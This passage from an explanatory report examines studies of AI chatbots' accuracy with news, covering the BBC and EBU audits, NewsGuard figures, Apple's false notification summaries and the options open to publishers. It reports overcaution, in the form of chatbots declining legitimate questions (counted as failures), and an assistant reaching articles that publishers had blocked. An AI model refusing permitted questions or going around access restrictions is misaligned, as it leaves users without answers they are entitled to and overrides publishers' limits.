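| Full Fact | Daily for ten weeks | Answer 22 everyday and civic questions | Full Fact's team | Mixed |

A broader definition of error can produce a much higher error rate. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that an answer about the American midterm elections is flawed, meaning that it contains a factual error, has a clear partisan lean or cites a foreign state-controlled outlet. An answer could therefore be correct in Suzgun and Zou's test but flawed in Forum AI's.

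The BBC's part of the two broadcasters' studies is the closest thing to a repeated test. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with samples of 362 and 237 answers. The questions and some definitions changed between rounds. The BBC switched from paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

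By contrast, NewsGuard's audits found that the share of chatbot responses repeating false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same year, refusals fell from 31% to zero. If the remaining answers were correct, their share rose from 51% to 65%, so the chatbots gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. Editors who prefer no answer to a wrong one would still conclude that the chatbots had got worse.

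Refusals can also count as failures. Lin and Blachez reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (August 2026) that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

Assistants have probably become more accurate on straightforward factual questions, given the BBC comparison and the high scores in Suzgun and Zou's test. The evidence that their sourcing has improved is weaker. The BBC saw improvement in three of the four assistants it tested, but the Tow Center and the EBU's wider study tested models that are now old. The EBU was still citing its 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

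Broadcasters and publishers also stand to gain when assistants perform poorly. Assistants compete with them for readers, and the EBU study includes demands for more control over content and more prominent links. NewsGuard's ratings are worth more if chatbots handle sources badly. These interests don't make the findings wrong. The EBU reported the BBC's improved figures, NPR published a result that favoured chatbots, and Suzgun and Zou independently found serious problems with retrieval. But interested parties chose many of the questions and decided what counted as significant, so outside researchers should repeat the tests.

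### Apple's news notifications

Publishers had their clearest success with Apple. In December 2024, the company introduced an iPhone feature in Britain that used AI to combine several notifications into one summary. It produced a summary under the BBC's name with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC complained. Another summary, under The New York Times's name, stated that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant.

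Apple promised in early January to make clearer when a notification was an AI summary. By then the feature had also sent an alert saying Luke Littler was the world darts champion before he had played the final. In mid-January, about five weeks after the BBC's complaint, Apple announced it would suspend summaries for news and entertainment apps.

Apple's notification summaries for news apps returned in September 2025 with iOS 26, an iPhone software update. Users now had to turn them on, and Apple warned that summarising might change a headline's meaning and that users should verify the information. Neither the choice nor the warning makes a summary more accurate, so readers have to check it, which largely defeats the purpose of a one-line notification.

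The BBC had unusually good evidence for its complaint. The false statement appeared under the BBC's name, on a screen that anyone could photograph, and was easy to compare with the original alerts. If a chatbot makes a mistake when merging several articles into a private answer, the publisher may never learn of it.

### What publishers can do from outside

Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask an assistant's crawler, the program that collects web pages, to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 extracts from articles it should not have been able to access. Suzgun and Zou found signs that blocking can work: Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 almost never cited the BBC, which enforces its restrictions, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its answers. Blocking protects the publisher's content but does not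 improve the assistant's answers. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article when it could not crawl the original, and readers of a copy may miss later corrections to the original.

Licensing gives the AI company direct access to a publisher's work, but the Tow Center found that it does not guarantee accurate citation. Time had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, also had a deal with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of ten Chronicle extracts and gave no link for it. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said the AI companies intended to present partners' work accurately but had not committed to being 100% accurate. A stricter licence could require a link to the original, a visible date and the removal of withdrawn text within an hour, with a penalty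 for failures. The publisher would still need to test regularly whether the company complied.

Publishers can record corrections in a software-readable field using Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling web pages. This would help with stories that change, but only if an assistant fetched the page again, read the field and stopped using older copies. None of the tests above measured whether any assistant does so. Full Fact (2026) gives some reason to doubt it, since several models gave its researchers misinformation both before and after it published fact-checks on the same claims. Researchers cited by NPR found that fact-checks may greatly improve answers once they enter a model's training data, but a newspaper that has named the wrong suspect needs assistants to use its correction before the next model is released.

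Publishers can also write standards for assistants. The EBU and BBC released the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) alongside their study. Its standards are accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sources that readers can check. It also describes 38 kinds of failure, most of them with examples, which makes it much more useful to a developer than a code of ethics. Some of these failures, such as altered quotations, would be fairly easy to test for automatically. Others still depend on an editor's judgement. For example, the Toolkit lists both refusing a legitimate question and answering with too much confidence as failures, but a developer has to decide how much doubt justifies a refusal. The later tests and the EBU's continued demands do not show that the Toolkit has changed how assistants behave.

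Publishing specific errors has had more visible effects. Microsoft no longer generated AI summaries for the failed queries NPR sent it, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. These fixes may be narrow, since removing the summary for a question about a monastery does not prevent the same mistake about a hospital. NPR did not run a second test with new questions.

The EBU and its members were also pressing the European Union and national authorities to enforce existing rules in October 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). At a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, the EBU was still calling for "enforceable accountability" on the accuracy of AI-generated news. A regulator that agreed would need to decide which problems a rule should cover. In the EBU's own study, a rule against significant issues of any kind would have applied to 45% of answers, compared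 with 20% for a rule against accuracy problems alone.
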